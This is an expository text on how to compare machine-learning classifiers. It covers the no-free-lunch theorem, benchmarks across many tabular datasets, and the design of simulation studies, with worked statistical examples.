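A hospital that has to install one of the two classifiers should install A's, other things being equal. The choice concerns only this hospital's patients, so the hospital benefits just as much if A wins because of the interaction, that is, because A suits these patients. The 0.99 is the relevant probability, provided future patients resemble the test patients.

One dataset can also show that a method works on some real data. A new method may rest on assumptions that no real data satisfy, or may fail when values are missing and labels are wrong. A score clearly above chance on real patient records rules out the worst case, that the method fails on all real data. The dataset doesn't have to be typical, because the claim is only that the method works on at least one real problem.

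One dataset can be enough to refute a universal claim. A reliable win for A on one population disproves the claim that B is at least as accurate as A on every problem, even if the researcher went looking for that population. *Elaboration on Two Points Raised* (Holte, 2006) gives an example from one of fifteen standard datasets. Always guessing the more common class was right 70.3% of the time, while a decision tree that used the value of one feature was right only 67.2% of the time. If this gap isn't noise, it disproves the claim that learning from a feature always beats ignoring it. Such a result would not refute the claim that B is *usually* better, because that claim allows for exceptions.

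### The no-free-lunch theorem

Researchers often cite the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that no method can be better than another in general. David Wolpert published the first version for classification in the 1990s. In the theorem's simplest form, all learning methods have the same average error rate on cases outside the training set, if the average gives equal weight to every possible way of labelling the cases.

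Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose the training set contains six of the eight kinds. The other two can have four possible combinations of labels. Any classifier gets both right under one combination, one right under two combinations, and neither right under the last, so its error rate on these two kinds, averaged over the four combinations, is 50%. This holds for a method that extends the pattern in the training data, for one that predicts the opposite, and for one that ignores the data.

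In terms of the score decomposition, the theorem describes a range of datasets on which every method effect is zero and all the differences between methods are interaction. It doesn't show that real problems form such a range. The theorem gives every labelling equal weight, so the labels of the cases seen so far carry no information about the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore regard this assumption as equivalent to saying that learning is impossible, and they think Wolpert has to justify it.

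Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, had already written that the equal weighting is a mathematical tool, not a claim about the world. Wolpert argues that a method does well only to the extent that it matches the problems it is used on. Showing that real problems are not uniformly distributed doesn't show which method suits them. In one of Wolpert's examples, a scientist runs cross-validation and picks the method with the *worst* score. Averaged over all possible labellings, this does as well as picking the best. Almost nobody would work this way, which suggests to Wolpert that scientists share an assumption about the world that they have never managed to write down.

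Part of that assumption can be tested. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets. Almost no uniformly random labelling can be compressed much, but the real labels shrank a lot, so the researchers could reject with very high confidence the idea that those labels were uniformly random. They also reshaped tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The networks still generalised, even though the tables had no spatial structure. This is evidence that real problems have enough in common for one method to do well on many of them. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) reports the common objection that the theorem's uniform setting is unlikely to apply to real data and so has little practical meaning.

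However, past success can't prove that the next problem will be similar. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) apply the counting argument one level up, treating whole problems as the cases. Every possible next problem is consistent with those a researcher has already solved, no matter how many there are, and equal weighting again makes all of these possibilities equally likely. Expecting the next problem to resemble the earlier ones therefore requires an assumption that didn't come from those problems. The 0.68 in the hospital example depends on such an assumption, namely that the next dataset comes from the same distribution as this one.

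Sterkenburg and Grünwald state a weaker version that is more useful for choosing between logistic regression and random forests, because it doesn't require equal weighting. For every method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. No such method is therefore best everywhere, but one could still beat another on most real problems, or even on every problem in a limited range such as hospital readmissions.

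### Hand's argument about small gains

Even for a single population, the best classifier can change if the population changes. Hand (2006) argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that populations often do change, and that this makes many published improvements worthless in practice. He observed that simple methods capture most of what is predictable. On ten standard datasets he chose at random, linear discriminant analysis achieved at least 85% of the best published method's improvement over guessing the most common class. The remaining gains come from finer details of the data, which Hand expected to change first.

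The main example used a British bank's records of 24-month personal loans taken out between 1993 and 1997. Hand trained a decision tree and a linear discriminant on 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers and applied both to other customers in order of arrival, up to the 60,000th. The tree had lower costs at first, but its lead faded at around the 40,000th customer. The bank has to wait two years to find out which loans went bad. It would therefore have reached about the 40,000th customer before it had complete outcomes for the first 5,000 and could build a classifier, so the tree would have gone into use just as its advantage was disappearing.

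In one of several replies the journal published, Friedman agreed that populations change and that comparisons are often unreliable, but read Hand's table differently. On more than half of the ten datasets, the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method, and on one it made nearly six times as many (error rates of 8.3% and 1.4%). A post office whose zip code reader makes twice as many errors has twice as much misdirected mail. Friedman acknowledged that the best published result probably looks better than it should because it was selected for its low error rate. Both readings of the table are arithmetically correct, and which one matters depends on how serious an error is.

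Friedman also denied that older methods are naturally safer when a population changes. Most modern methods have a setting that limits how closely they fit the training data, and a researcher who expects change can turn it further than cross-validation recommends. Hand replied in *Rejoinder* (2006) that this is fine for those who know how far to turn it, but that otherwise there is no reason to expect the restrained modern method to beat the simple one. He accepted that there had been substantial advances, and that the disagreement might partly reflect experience in different fields, since Friedman had science and engineering in mind and Hand had credit scoring and fraud. Friedman's confidence in methods that combine many trees has been borne out at least by their use, since they made up four of the eight popular methods that Orzechowski and Moore used to build their benchmark in 2021.

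Stine (2006), in *Comment*, was sympathetic to Hand's argument but wanted more real examples in which complex methods failed, and supplied one. Stine had helped a company build a classifier to identify promising job applicants, and it passed the usual validation checks. It took two years to learn which employees had succeeded, and by then the economy and the applicants had changed. The company had also rearranged its application form to emphasise the questions the classifier relied on, so the answers probably no longer measured the same things. The classifier performed disappointingly, although Stine doubted that any other would have worked well. The example supports Hand's point about changing populations more than the preference for simple methods.

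Holte showed that if only the costs of errors or the proportions of the two classes are uncertain, a researcher can plot each classifier's expected cost over all the possibilities and see where one beats the other, so a small difference can still be meaningful. On a Japanese credit dataset, a full decision tree was better over part of the range and a one-feature rule over the rest. Holte conceded that such a plot doesn't help when the cases within a class change, which was still an open problem in 2006.

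Hand's loan data are also one dataset, so they show that a changing population can erase a complex method's lead, but not how often this happens. *Comment* (2006), a reply from the credit industry, does report that the nature of the work pushes practitioners towards simple techniques. In a mild version of the problem at the hospital, the true difference between the two classifiers would shift randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the probability that A's classifier is still better next year would be 0.93 instead of 0.99. If the shift tends to reduce A's lead, as it did for the bank's tree, the probability is even lower, and a smaller p-value on the old patients wouldn't raise it.

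## What more real datasets add

When a researcher compares classifiers A and B on one dataset, the difference in performance combines how much better A is in general with how well A happens to suit those data, and one dataset can't separate the two. Running both classifiers on several datasets gives several differences. Their average estimates the general difference between the classifiers, and their spread shows how much the difference changes from one dataset to another.

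Suppose A leads B by 2, 5, −1, 4 and 0 points at five hospitals. The average lead is 2 points and the standard deviation is about 2.5. Dividing by the square root of 5 gives a standard error of 1.1 for the average. The 95% interval runs from about −1.2 to 5.2 points, so five hospitals are too few to tell which method is better on average. Part of the spread is noise from the finite test sets. If each lead has a standard error of 0.9 points, the variance of the true leads is about 6.5 − 0.8 = 5.7, so their standard deviation is about 2.4.

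Adding more hospitals would narrow the interval around A's average lead, but it would not reduce how much the lead varies between hospitals. If 500 hospitals showed the same average and standard deviation, the researcher would know the average lead to within about 0.2 points, and A would still be the worse method at roughly one hospital in five.

### Datasets as patients

Boulesteix and colleagues, who compare datasets to patients, also compare a simulation to a laboratory or animal experiment and a study on many real datasets to a clinical trial. The organisers of a trial write down eligibility rules before they start, and researchers comparing classifiers could do the same, for example by setting limits on the number of cases or the share of missing values. Boulesteix and colleagues accept three reasons for leaving datasets out: their scores would be too noisy or need too much computation,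 the data are of poor quality, or the study concerns only one kind of data. Researchers may also want to leave out datasets on which their new method will probably lose. This is sometimes legitimate, but the paper must then state clearly that its conclusions cover only datasets that suit the method.

Researchers have to set the rules for including datasets before they see the results. Even an honest researcher can easily think of a reason why a dataset never belonged in the study once a method has performed badly or crashed on it. Clinical trials keep patients in the analysis even if they stop taking the drug, because dropping them can bias the result. Boulesteix and colleagues suggest treating datasets the same way. For example, if a method produces no result on a dataset, researchers can keep the dataset and give the method the score of a simple reference method.

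The number of datasets a study needs depends on the smallest average difference worth detecting, δ, and on the standard deviation of the difference across datasets, σ. For a test at the usual 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ, the number is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 7.85 × σ²/δ²

| Standard deviation across datasets | To detect 2 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points |
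|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50 | 22 | 8 |
| 7 points | 97 | 43 | 16 |
| 10 points | 197 | 88 | 32 |

If the difference between two classifiers has a standard deviation of 7 points across datasets, as is common for gene-activity data, a study needs 43 datasets to detect an average difference of 3 points. Boulesteix and colleagues looked at eight studies that compared existing methods on such data, and six of them used 2 to 11 datasets.

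The formula treats the datasets as a random sample, an assumption that fits datasets less well than patients. Sick people usually seek medical help, so a trial can recruit from something close to the population of interest, but every way of obtaining datasets is selective. It also isn't clear what counts as one dataset, since researchers can split or merge them. Boulesteix and colleagues conclude that the results hold only for the source of the data, such as a particular repository, and are not proper inferences about a population.

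### Random forests against logistic regression in 2018

Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix (2018) applied these ideas in *Random forest versus logistic regression*. They compared only two methods, which they knew equally well, and ran random forests with default settings because most users do. OpenML then held about 20,000 datasets. They kept two-class problems with no missing values and no more features than cases, then removed duplicates, files that would not load and data that were obviously simulated, which left 273 datasets. They dropped eight more that took too long or failed and another 22 on which at least one method produced no result, which left 243.

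| Measure | Average advantage of random forests | Standard deviation across datasets | Datasets on which random forests did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.9 points | 6.7 points | 69.0% |
| AUC | 0.041 | 0.088 | 72.3% |
| Brier score | 0.027 | 0.054 | 71.5% |

(The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the label, so the advantage here is a lower score.)

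The 95% interval for the average accuracy advantage runs from about 2 to 4 points, so random forests were clearly better on average over this collection. But the standard deviation was more than twice the average, and logistic regression was at least as accurate on nearly a third of the 243 datasets. When logistic regression was more accurate, the difference was small, so much of the average advantage comes from datasets on which random forests were far more accurate.

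Dropping the 22 datasets goes against advice Boulesteix had published a year earlier. Random forests failed on features with more than 53 categories, and logistic regression failed when the test data contained a category missing from the training data. Couronné and colleagues didn't want to repair the data, which is reasonable for a study of this size. But a hospital whose records have such features would want to know about the failures.

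The choice of datasets also affected the size of the advantage. *Don’t dismiss logistic regression*, a 2020 study, compared the same two methods on 556 datasets from the same repository and found an average AUC advantage of 0.061 for random forests. On the 277 of those datasets with 5 to 110 features and 50 to 2,500 cases, the advantage was 0.077, almost double the figure from 2018. Both larger figures lie outside the 2018 study's 95% interval of 0.031 to 0.054. That interval covers only the chance involved in drawing datasets under one set of rules, and different rules give a different average. (The two studies may also have run the methods somewhat differently.)

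### Current methods for tabular data

More recent comparisons on tabular data include other methods, such as gradient-boosted trees and tabular foundation models. Gradient-boosted trees are decision trees grown one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on many other tables. Given a new training table, such a model predicts the labels of new cases with no further training. The tables used to train these models in advance are often artificial, which makes the models awkward to judge by simulation.

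*TabArena* (2025) compares methods of all these kinds on 51 datasets and adds new methods as they appear. *Beyond IID* (2026) extends it to 142 datasets and to harder tasks. In its June 2026 results on 11 methods, foundation models came out ahead on small tables and on tasks where a random split suits the application. With up to 100,000 training rows, they were also competitive when the test cases came later than the training cases. They lost to boosted trees and conventionally trained neural networks on larger tables, and on tasks where the test cases come from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. So a hospital predicting outcomes for more of its own patients and a company selling one classifier to many hospitals may need different methods, even if both start from the same records.

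Some of the researchers work for Prior Labs, a company that develops foundation models, so their finding that these models lose on grouped data is more credible than their finding that the models win elsewhere. Two of the three foundation models did not run on tables with more than 100,000 training rows, so the researchers gave them the scores of a default random forest. The conclusion about foundation models on large tables therefore depends mainly on the third model.

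Foundation models also do well in medicine. *TabBioMed* (2026) compares 21 methods on 94 biomedical datasets and counts how often each family had a method in the top five. Foundation models had one there on 88 datasets, tree-based methods on 57, other neural networks on 48 and classical methods on 41. These counts don't compare families fairly, because a family with more entrants has more chances to place one in the top five, but they do show that the top five usually included more than one family. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) makes the related point that benchmarks overlook strengths that no other method can replace.

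### How close a ranking comes to the ideal one

*STRABLE* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 tables that contain both text and numbers. It estimates how closely its ranking of methods matches the ideal ranking, which would come from averaging scores over the whole population of such tables. It measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 minus twice the share of method pairs that two rankings order differently. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and rankings that disagree on half of the pairs have a τ of 0.

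Take a single pair first. Suppose A leads B by Δ on average, and the lead varies across datasets with standard deviation ν. Over N randomly drawn datasets, the average lead has a standard deviation of ν/√N, so the benchmark puts the two methods in the right order with probability

p = Φ(√N × Δ/ν)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For random forests and logistic regression, Δ/ν was 2.9/6.7 = 0.43. One random dataset would give the right order with probability 0.67, ten would give it with probability 0.91, and 108 almost certainly. If Δ/ν were only 0.05, even 108 datasets would get the order right just 70% of the time. A large average lead is not enough if the results swing widely. A rival 20 points behind is harder to rule out than one 5 points behind if its lead or deficit varies five times as much from dataset to dataset.

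Nobody knows the ideal ranking, so *STRABLE* first compared rankings from separate parts of its collection. Rankings from two separate sets of 54 tables had an average τ of about 0.86, which means they disagreed on about 7% of pairs, and rankings from smaller sets agreed less. *STRABLE* then fitted a curve to these results, whose shape comes from the formula above, and extended it to two separate benchmarks of 108 tables each. Rankings from those benchmarks should have a τ of about 0.90 and disagree on about 5% of pairs.

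Each of those two benchmarks would make its own mistakes, so they should disagree with each other more often than either disagrees with the ideal ranking. One benchmark gets a pair wrong with probability 1 − p, and two benchmarks disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p). The second probability is larger by a factor of 2p, which is close to 2 for clear-cut pairs and close to 1 for near ties. *STRABLE* uses √2, or about 1.41. This factor follows from the theory if near ties cause most of the disagreement, and it matches the value measured on the benchmark's own data. Dividing 5% by 1.41 gives 3.5% of pairs in the wrong order, or a τ of about 0.93. Factors of 1 and 2 would give τ values of 0.90 and 0.95.

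With 20 methods there are 190 pairs, so 3.5% is about 7 pairs. Most of them would be pairs of nearly equal methods, and the top two methods could well be one of those pairs.

The calculation assumes that the 108 tables are independent random draws from one population, but the researchers picked them by hand from 33 sources. Both halves of the collection share whatever bias the picking introduced, so comparing them can't reveal it. Tables from one source can also land in both halves, which would make the halves agree more closely than two benchmarks assembled by different people would.

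The ranking depends heavily on the mix of tables. The ranking on the one-third of tables with the most words per cell was almost uncorrelated with the ranking on the one-third with the fewest (τ ≈ 0.09). Free text was the main kind of text in only five tables, and on those five the methods that process text with large language models moved into the top ten. A population with more tables like these would have a different ideal ranking. Of the 108 tasks, 76 involve predicting a number, so the 0.93 is not specifically a result about classification.

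### How researchers choose datasets

Few studies use close to a hundred datasets. Lange and colleagues conclude from several surveys that most real-data studies use one or a few. Among 215 machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2010, a quarter used a single dataset and more than half used two to ten. Among 103 papers at major conferences between 2016 and 2021, over 65% used three or fewer. The surveys end in 2021, so practice may have changed since.

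The same few datasets also recur across studies. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the data used in 73 empirical papers on oversampling, most of which propose a new method. Oversampling adds artificial cases of a rare class to the training data so that a learning method does not ignore that class. SMOTE, the standard technique since 2002, places each new case on the line between a rare case and one of its nearest rare neighbours.

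Together, the 73 papers used 775 datasets, but many were versions of one another. For example, researchers have split the yeast dataset into many two-class problems by setting different classes against each other, and two of the resulting datasets contain the same 51 rare cases. Grouping the versions by source leaves 491 families, 41 of which account for half of all uses. The ecoli, yeast and glass families each appear in about half of the papers. The reviewers chose the papers for their influence, so these figures describe only the best-known part of the literature.

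Versions of one source do not give fully independent results. Intharah and colleagues ranked the margins by which new methods beat or lost to SMOTE within each paper, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two versions of one source were 0.29 apart on average, compared with 0.34 when the reviewers shuffled the family labels. The dependence is weak, and it showed up only in the size of the margin, not in which method won. But it adds up when a study relies on many versions. If each source supplies m versions and the results on any two of them have correlation r, then M datasets provide as much information about the average as

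M / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, forty datasets made up of four versions each of ten sources are worth 25.

Two papers that appear to use the same dataset may be using different data. Of the 192 datasets for which at least two papers state a size, 90 are listed with more than one size. The dataset called thyroid has 7,200 cases in five papers and 720 in four. Among all the entries with a stated size, half have 800 cases or fewer, so someone with a million records can learn little from them. This narrowness extends beyond oversampling research. In *PMLB*, Olson, La Cava and colleagues (2017) assembled 165 datasets from the most popular collections and found that the collections lacked the diversity needed to compare methods properly.

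New oversampling methods beat SMOTE in 79% of comparisons, excluding ties, in the papers that introduced them. Intharah and colleagues suspected that some authors might have modified datasets in ways that favoured their own method, but found no sign of this, since new methods won less often on modified or artificial data (75%) than on original data (80%). However, independent studies found that oversampling helps less when the learning method is strong and the researcher tunes the threshold for predicting the rare class.

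### When a ranking carries over

Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set in 2019. Every image classifier they tested lost accuracy on it, but the order of the classifiers barely changed, so heavy reuse of the old test set had not produced a false ranking. Because they tested already fitted classifiers on a close copy of the original population, the result does not show whether the methods behind those classifiers would rank the same way on another problem.

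For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset on the scale of ImageNet but with different classes and noisier pictures from the web, and trained well-known network designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Each design's improvement over earlier ones was also strongly correlated between the two datasets.

The formula for p suggests that a ranking from one dataset carries over to others when the average differences between methods are large compared with how much those differences vary across datasets. This may explain why the rankings carried over here, since image networks improved a great deal over the years these designs span. Both studies compare neural networks trained on a very large number of pictures, so their results are no reason to expect rankings to carry over for methods as different as logistic regression and random forests,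 or for tables with a few hundred rows.

Evidence from tabular data indicates that averages over many datasets generalize much better than single results. Random forests beat logistic regression by almost as much on the 67 biomedical datasets in the 2018 study as on the others, even though the winner varied between individual datasets. In *STRABLE*, the rankings for seven of eight fields agreed with the overall ranking about as closely as expected for random groups of the same number of tables. The exception was food, which had only six tables and a τ of 0.27. With groups this small, the comparison could easily miss a real difference between fields.

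### From one winner to dataset characteristics

Carolin Strobl and Friedrich Leisch argue in *Against the "one method fits all data sets" philosophy* (2022) that searching for a single best method is often misguided and rests on unwarranted assumptions. They would rather find out which characteristics of a dataset go with good or bad performance of each method. On this view, the standard deviation of the difference between random forests and logistic regression (6.7 points) is more interesting than the average difference (2.9 points), because researchers should try to explain why the difference varies across datasets.

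Couronné and colleagues tried this with simple characteristics. The advantage of random forests grew with the number of features (rank correlation 0.33) but had almost no correlation with the number of cases (−0.03). On datasets with fewer than five features, random forests did comparatively poorly. Intharah and colleagues also found that new oversampling methods beat SMOTE more often when the rare cases were mixed in with the common ones, while how rare the class was made no clear difference. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) applies the same idea to current methods on TabArena's 51 datasets.

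Relations like these are useful for choosing a method. A hospital whose data has forty features has some reason to prefer random forests to logistic regression, whatever the cause of the pattern. But the relations are still correlations, like subgroup results in medicine. A trial may find that a drug works better in older patients, but the researchers did not assign the patients their ages, and older patients differ from younger ones in other ways. Similarly, datasets with many features may also come from different fields or have more complicated boundaries between the classes. Couronné and colleagues warn about this kind of confounding and add that their results may depend on the particular mix of characteristics in their 243 datasets.

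They also ran a small experiment on a single biomedical dataset with 11,183 cases, so differences between datasets can't explain the results. They repeatedly drew random subsets of one to six features and ran both methods on each subset. Logistic regression was more accurate with very few features and random forests with more. Changing the number of cases had little effect on the gap between the methods.

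This is stronger evidence that the number of features matters, but it comes from one dataset, and removing features also removes information about the class. Researchers can't control most other characteristics of real data. They can shrink a dataset, but they can't straighten the true boundary between its classes or change its Bayes error while holding everything else fixed.

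## Building a simulation with a known truth

A researcher who writes the data-generating mechanism can straighten the boundary between two classes, or double the noise, and leave everything else unchanged, but must also decide every property of the data. In *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, Morris, White and Crowther (2019) sort these decisions under five headings (ADEMP): aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands (the quantities the study sets out to learn), methods and performance measures. Their guide comes from medical statistics, where simulations mostly check estimates such as the effect of a drug. Of 100 simulation studies they sampled from one journal's 2015 volume, only three were mainly about prediction. The headings still work for classifiers, and *Tidy simulation* (2025), another guide, keeps them.

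### Aims

A simulation needs a more specific question than "Which method is better?" A study may aim to show that a method can work, to find where it fails, or to compare methods under conditions that users are likely to meet. Researchers looking for failures can use unrealistically extreme data, but those advising users have to defend the generator as realistic and should expect readers to ask whether it favours one of the methods.

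A usable aim specifies the methods and the property of the data being studied. For example, linear discriminant analysis, unlike quadratic discriminant analysis, assumes that both classes are equally spread out. A simulation can measure how much that assumption helps when it is true and how much it hurts when it is false. With a single feature, the linear method puts one cut-off halfway between the averages of the two classes. The quadratic method also estimates each class's spread separately and usually has two cut-offs, though one may lie so far out that it hardly matters.

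### Two generators that reverse the order

N(m, v) denotes a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Generator 1 draws one feature from N(−1, 1) for the first class and from N(1, 1) for the second, and the classes are equally common. The best rule is a single cut-off at 0. Each class has 15.9% of its cases on the wrong side, so the Bayes error is 15.9%.

In Generator 2 the classes are N(0, 1) and N(0, 9), so they have the same mean but the second has three times the standard deviation. A case near 0 probably belongs to the narrow class, and a case far out on either side to the wide one. The two densities cross where x² = (9/4) × ln 3, which is at about ±1.57. With cut-offs at both points, the rule misclassifies 11.6% of the narrow class and 40.0% of the wide class, or 25.8% on average. With only one cut-off, the lowest possible error rate is 37.9%, reached by keeping the cut-off at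 1.57 and assigning every case below it to the narrow class.

The two generators differ in both the means and the variances, so a third one helps to show which change matters.

| | Classes | Best single cut-off | Linear method, unlimited training data | Quadratic method, unlimited training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 | N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| In between | N(−1, 1) and N(1, 9) | 25.0% | 26.4% | 21.6% |
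| Generator 2 | N(0, 1) and N(0, 9) | 37.9% | 50.0% | 25.8% |

The last column is also the Bayes error. The first two rows differ only in the variance of one class, and that alone puts the quadratic method almost 5 points ahead. On Generator 2, no single cut-off has an error below 37.9%, so with enough training cases the quadratic method must beat any method that returns a single cut-off. The linear method does much worse than 37.9% because it puts its cut-off close to 0, where it is no better than random guessing.

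With few training cases, the linear method can have a lower error rate than the quadratic method on Generator 1. Both methods estimate the two means, but the quadratic method also estimates a separate spread for each class. The true spreads are equal, so any difference between the estimates is sampling error, which the quadratic method builds into its rule. Suppose a training set has five cases of each class, the sample means equal the true means, and the sample standard deviations are 1.4 and 0.6. The linear method puts its cut-off at 0 and reaches the Bayes error. The quadratic method puts cut-offs at 0.09 and 2.81 and has an error rate of 17.7%. Standard deviations at least this unequal occur in about 13% of training sets of this size.

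In *Estimating Continuous Distributions in Bayesian Classifiers*, John and Langley (1995) made this kind of comparison between a method that assumed each feature follows a normal distribution within each class and one that estimated the shape of the distribution from the data. When the assumption was true, the first method did better on small training sets, and the second caught up as the sets grew. John and Langley called the first method "helpless" when the assumption was false, because it could not represent the distribution.

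### Varying size, noise and dimension separately

Sample size is the easiest property to vary, because it leaves the data-generating process untouched. On Generator 1, the linear method's expected error rate with n training cases per class is very nearly

Φ(−1/√(1 + 1/(2n)))

where Φ is the normal probability defined earlier. This gives 17.1% with 10 training cases in total (including a tiny allowance for getting the classes the wrong way round), 16.5% with 20 and 16.0% with 100. The Bayes error stays at 15.9% throughout.

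A simulation can add noise in at least two ways. Flipping each label with probability 10% raises the Bayes error on Generator 1 to 22.7% but leaves the best cut-off at 0. Moving the class means in to −0.5 and 0.5 instead raises the Bayes error to 30.9% by putting more cases near the cut-off. A method that copes well with one kind of noise may cope badly with the other.

Dimension needs the most care. If each feature separates the classes equally well, with class means of −1 and 1, going from one feature to four independent ones lowers the Bayes error from 15.9% to 2.3%. Comparing results for one feature and four would then mix the effect of dimension with the effect of an easier problem. Dividing the means by the square root of the number of features keeps the Bayes error fixed. Adding features unrelated to the class also keeps it fixed, but tests whether a method can ignore them.

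Morris and colleagues recommend trying all combinations of the chosen values where possible. Changing one property at a time from a base case would not show that the quadratic method's advantage needs both unequal spreads and enough training cases. But the number of runs grows quickly. Four training sizes, three noise levels and three numbers of features make 36 combinations, and 400 repetitions of each means training every method 14,400 times. Fewer runs are needed if you vary one property at a time, use the results to predict an untried combination, and then run that combination as a check. None of the 100 studies in Morris and colleagues' sample had done this.

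Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2024) give an applied example of such a design in *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning*. They compared ways of tuning logistic regression to avoid overfitting small datasets. Each simulated patient had 12 features, five that affected the outcome and seven that did not. They multiplied all the coefficients by one number, chosen so that the true AUC was 0.7 or 0.8, and used a second number to set how common the outcome was, at 10% or 50%. With four training sizes, that makes 16 combinations.

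Pavlou and colleagues set the training sizes as fractions and multiples of a recommended size, which depends on the AUC and the outcome prevalence. The recommended size was 900 cases for an AUC of 0.7 and a prevalence of 50%, and 1,120 for an AUC of 0.8 and a prevalence of 10%. This suited their aim of learning how the methods behave near the recommended size. To isolate the effect of signal strength, a study would need to use the same number of training cases in every scenario.

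Researchers also choose the shape of the distributions, often for convenience. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) lists the artificial data that earlier researchers had used to test estimates of the Bayes error, and many were normal distributions. These are convenient because the Bayes error can be calculated from the parameters, but it is hard to tell whether a real dataset has the same structure. Researchers also decide whether the cases are independent. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) note in *Classifier Calibration at Scale* that a generator can enforce independence or deliberately violate it, for instance by drawing several records per patient, whereas nobody can confirm it for real data.

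### Estimands

For classifiers, the estimand is usually the difference between two methods' expected error rates at a stated training size. It can also be the error rate of one fitted classifier, or the excess error. Some studies test whether a method gets the class probabilities right or finds the features that matter.

Two methods that look comparable can estimate different quantities. Morris and colleagues give the example of two logistic regressions, one of which adjusts for an extra feature. The two models' estimates of a treatment effect differ even when both are correct. Excess error similarly depends on which features are used to define the Bayes error. Suppose the signal is spread evenly over 20 features and the Bayes error is 2.3%. If one method receives only five of the features, no classifier it returns can have an error below 15.9%. Its excess error is then over 13 points relative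 to the Bayes error for all 20 features, but may be close to zero relative to the Bayes error for those five, so the study has to state which one it means.

### Methods

A comparison should include the credible competing methods, and the researcher should tune and run all of them on the same simulated training sets. The researcher knows that the best cut-offs on Generator 2 are ±1.57, but no method may use that information. According to Morris and colleagues, a common pitfall is to confuse what the researcher knows about the simulation with the information available to a method.

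The known rule is still useful for checking the program. It should misclassify 25.8% of the cases in a very large sample from Generator 2. Some software takes the standard deviation where textbooks give the variance, and Morris and colleagues have seen several good programmers make mistakes because of this. If someone enters the variance, 9, instead of the standard deviation, 3, the same rule misclassifies 12.7%, which reveals the mistake. Generator 1 can't reveal it, because its variance and standard deviation are both 1.

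The plan also has to cover failures. The quadratic method needs at least two training cases of a class to estimate its spread. If a researcher draws ten cases with random labels, about 2% of the training sets have fewer than two cases of one class. Leaving those repetitions out would compare the methods only on training sets where the quadratic method works. An analyst whose method fails would try something else, so a simulation can do the same, for example by using the linear method whenever the quadratic one fails. The simulation then evaluates the combined procedure, and the report should describe the results as such.

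### Choosing the number of repetitions

Each repetition draws a training set, runs both methods on it and records the difference in their error rates. The average over R repetitions estimates the expected difference, and its Monte Carlo standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √R. If the standard deviation is 2 points, 400 repetitions give a standard error of 2/√400 = 0.1 points. Reducing it to 0.05 points would take 1,600 repetitions.

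Turned around, the formula gives the number of repetitions for a target precision:

R = (standard deviation / target standard error)²

The December 2025 study *Comparison of multivariable methods for determining cutpoints of biomarkers* chose its number of repetitions this way. Earlier research had reported standard deviations of up to 0.096 for the estimated cut-offs, and the study aimed for a standard error below 0.005. The formula gives 369 repetitions, which the study raised to 500 because the standard deviation was not known for every method. When there is no earlier research, a short pilot run can provide an estimate of the standard deviation. Percentages need more repetitions than many people expect. Estimating the share of training sets on which A beats B with a standard error of half a percentage point takes up to 10,000.

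Running both methods on the same training sets saves a lot of computing. Suppose each method's error rate has a standard deviation of 3 points across training sets. On shared training sets, the difference between the two error rates might have a standard deviation of only 2 points, because a poor training set hurts both methods. With separate training sets, that standard deviation would be about 4.2 points, and estimating the difference with the same precision would take 1,800 repetitions per method instead of 400.

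*Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies* (Pawel, Kook and Reeve, 2023) explains that a simulation with too few repetitions can miss real differences, and that the differences it does detect are more likely to be exaggerated or in the wrong direction. Suppose A's true lead is 0.3 points and the standard deviation of the lead across repetitions is 2 points. With 25 repetitions, the standard error is 0.4, and B comes out ahead 23% of the time. A's lead is significant only if it reaches about 0.8 points, so any significant lead for A is at least two and a half times the true lead.

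Pawel and colleagues compare adding repetitions until the favoured method performs best to stopping a clinical trial early without correcting for it, and they want researchers to fix the number of repetitions in advance. Morris and colleagues see it as a convenience of simulation that more repetitions take only computing time. The two positions are compatible as long as the researcher stops when the Monte Carlo standard error is small enough, whatever the difference between the methods is at that point. In the 2015 sample, 87 of the 100 studies stated a number of repetitions, but only four of those justified it, and 93 did not mention Monte Carlo standard errors.

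Even when the Monte Carlo standard error is small, the method that is better on average can still lose on many training sets. If A leads by an average of 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.1, it is almost certainly the better method on this generator. But if the differences between the methods across training sets follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, A produces the better classifier on only 56% of training sets.

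### New training samples and new test samples

The standard deviation of 2 points combines variation from the training sets with noise from the test sets. If each test set has 1,000 cases and adds 0.9 points of noise, as in the hospital example, and the training sets contribute 1.8 points, the total is about 2.

| Design | What it estimates | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 training sets, each with 1,000 new test cases | Average difference between the methods | 0.10 points |
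| 400 training sets, each with 50,000 new test cases | Average difference between the methods | 0.09 points |
| One training set, 400 test sets of 1,000 cases | Difference between two fitted classifiers | 0.04 points |

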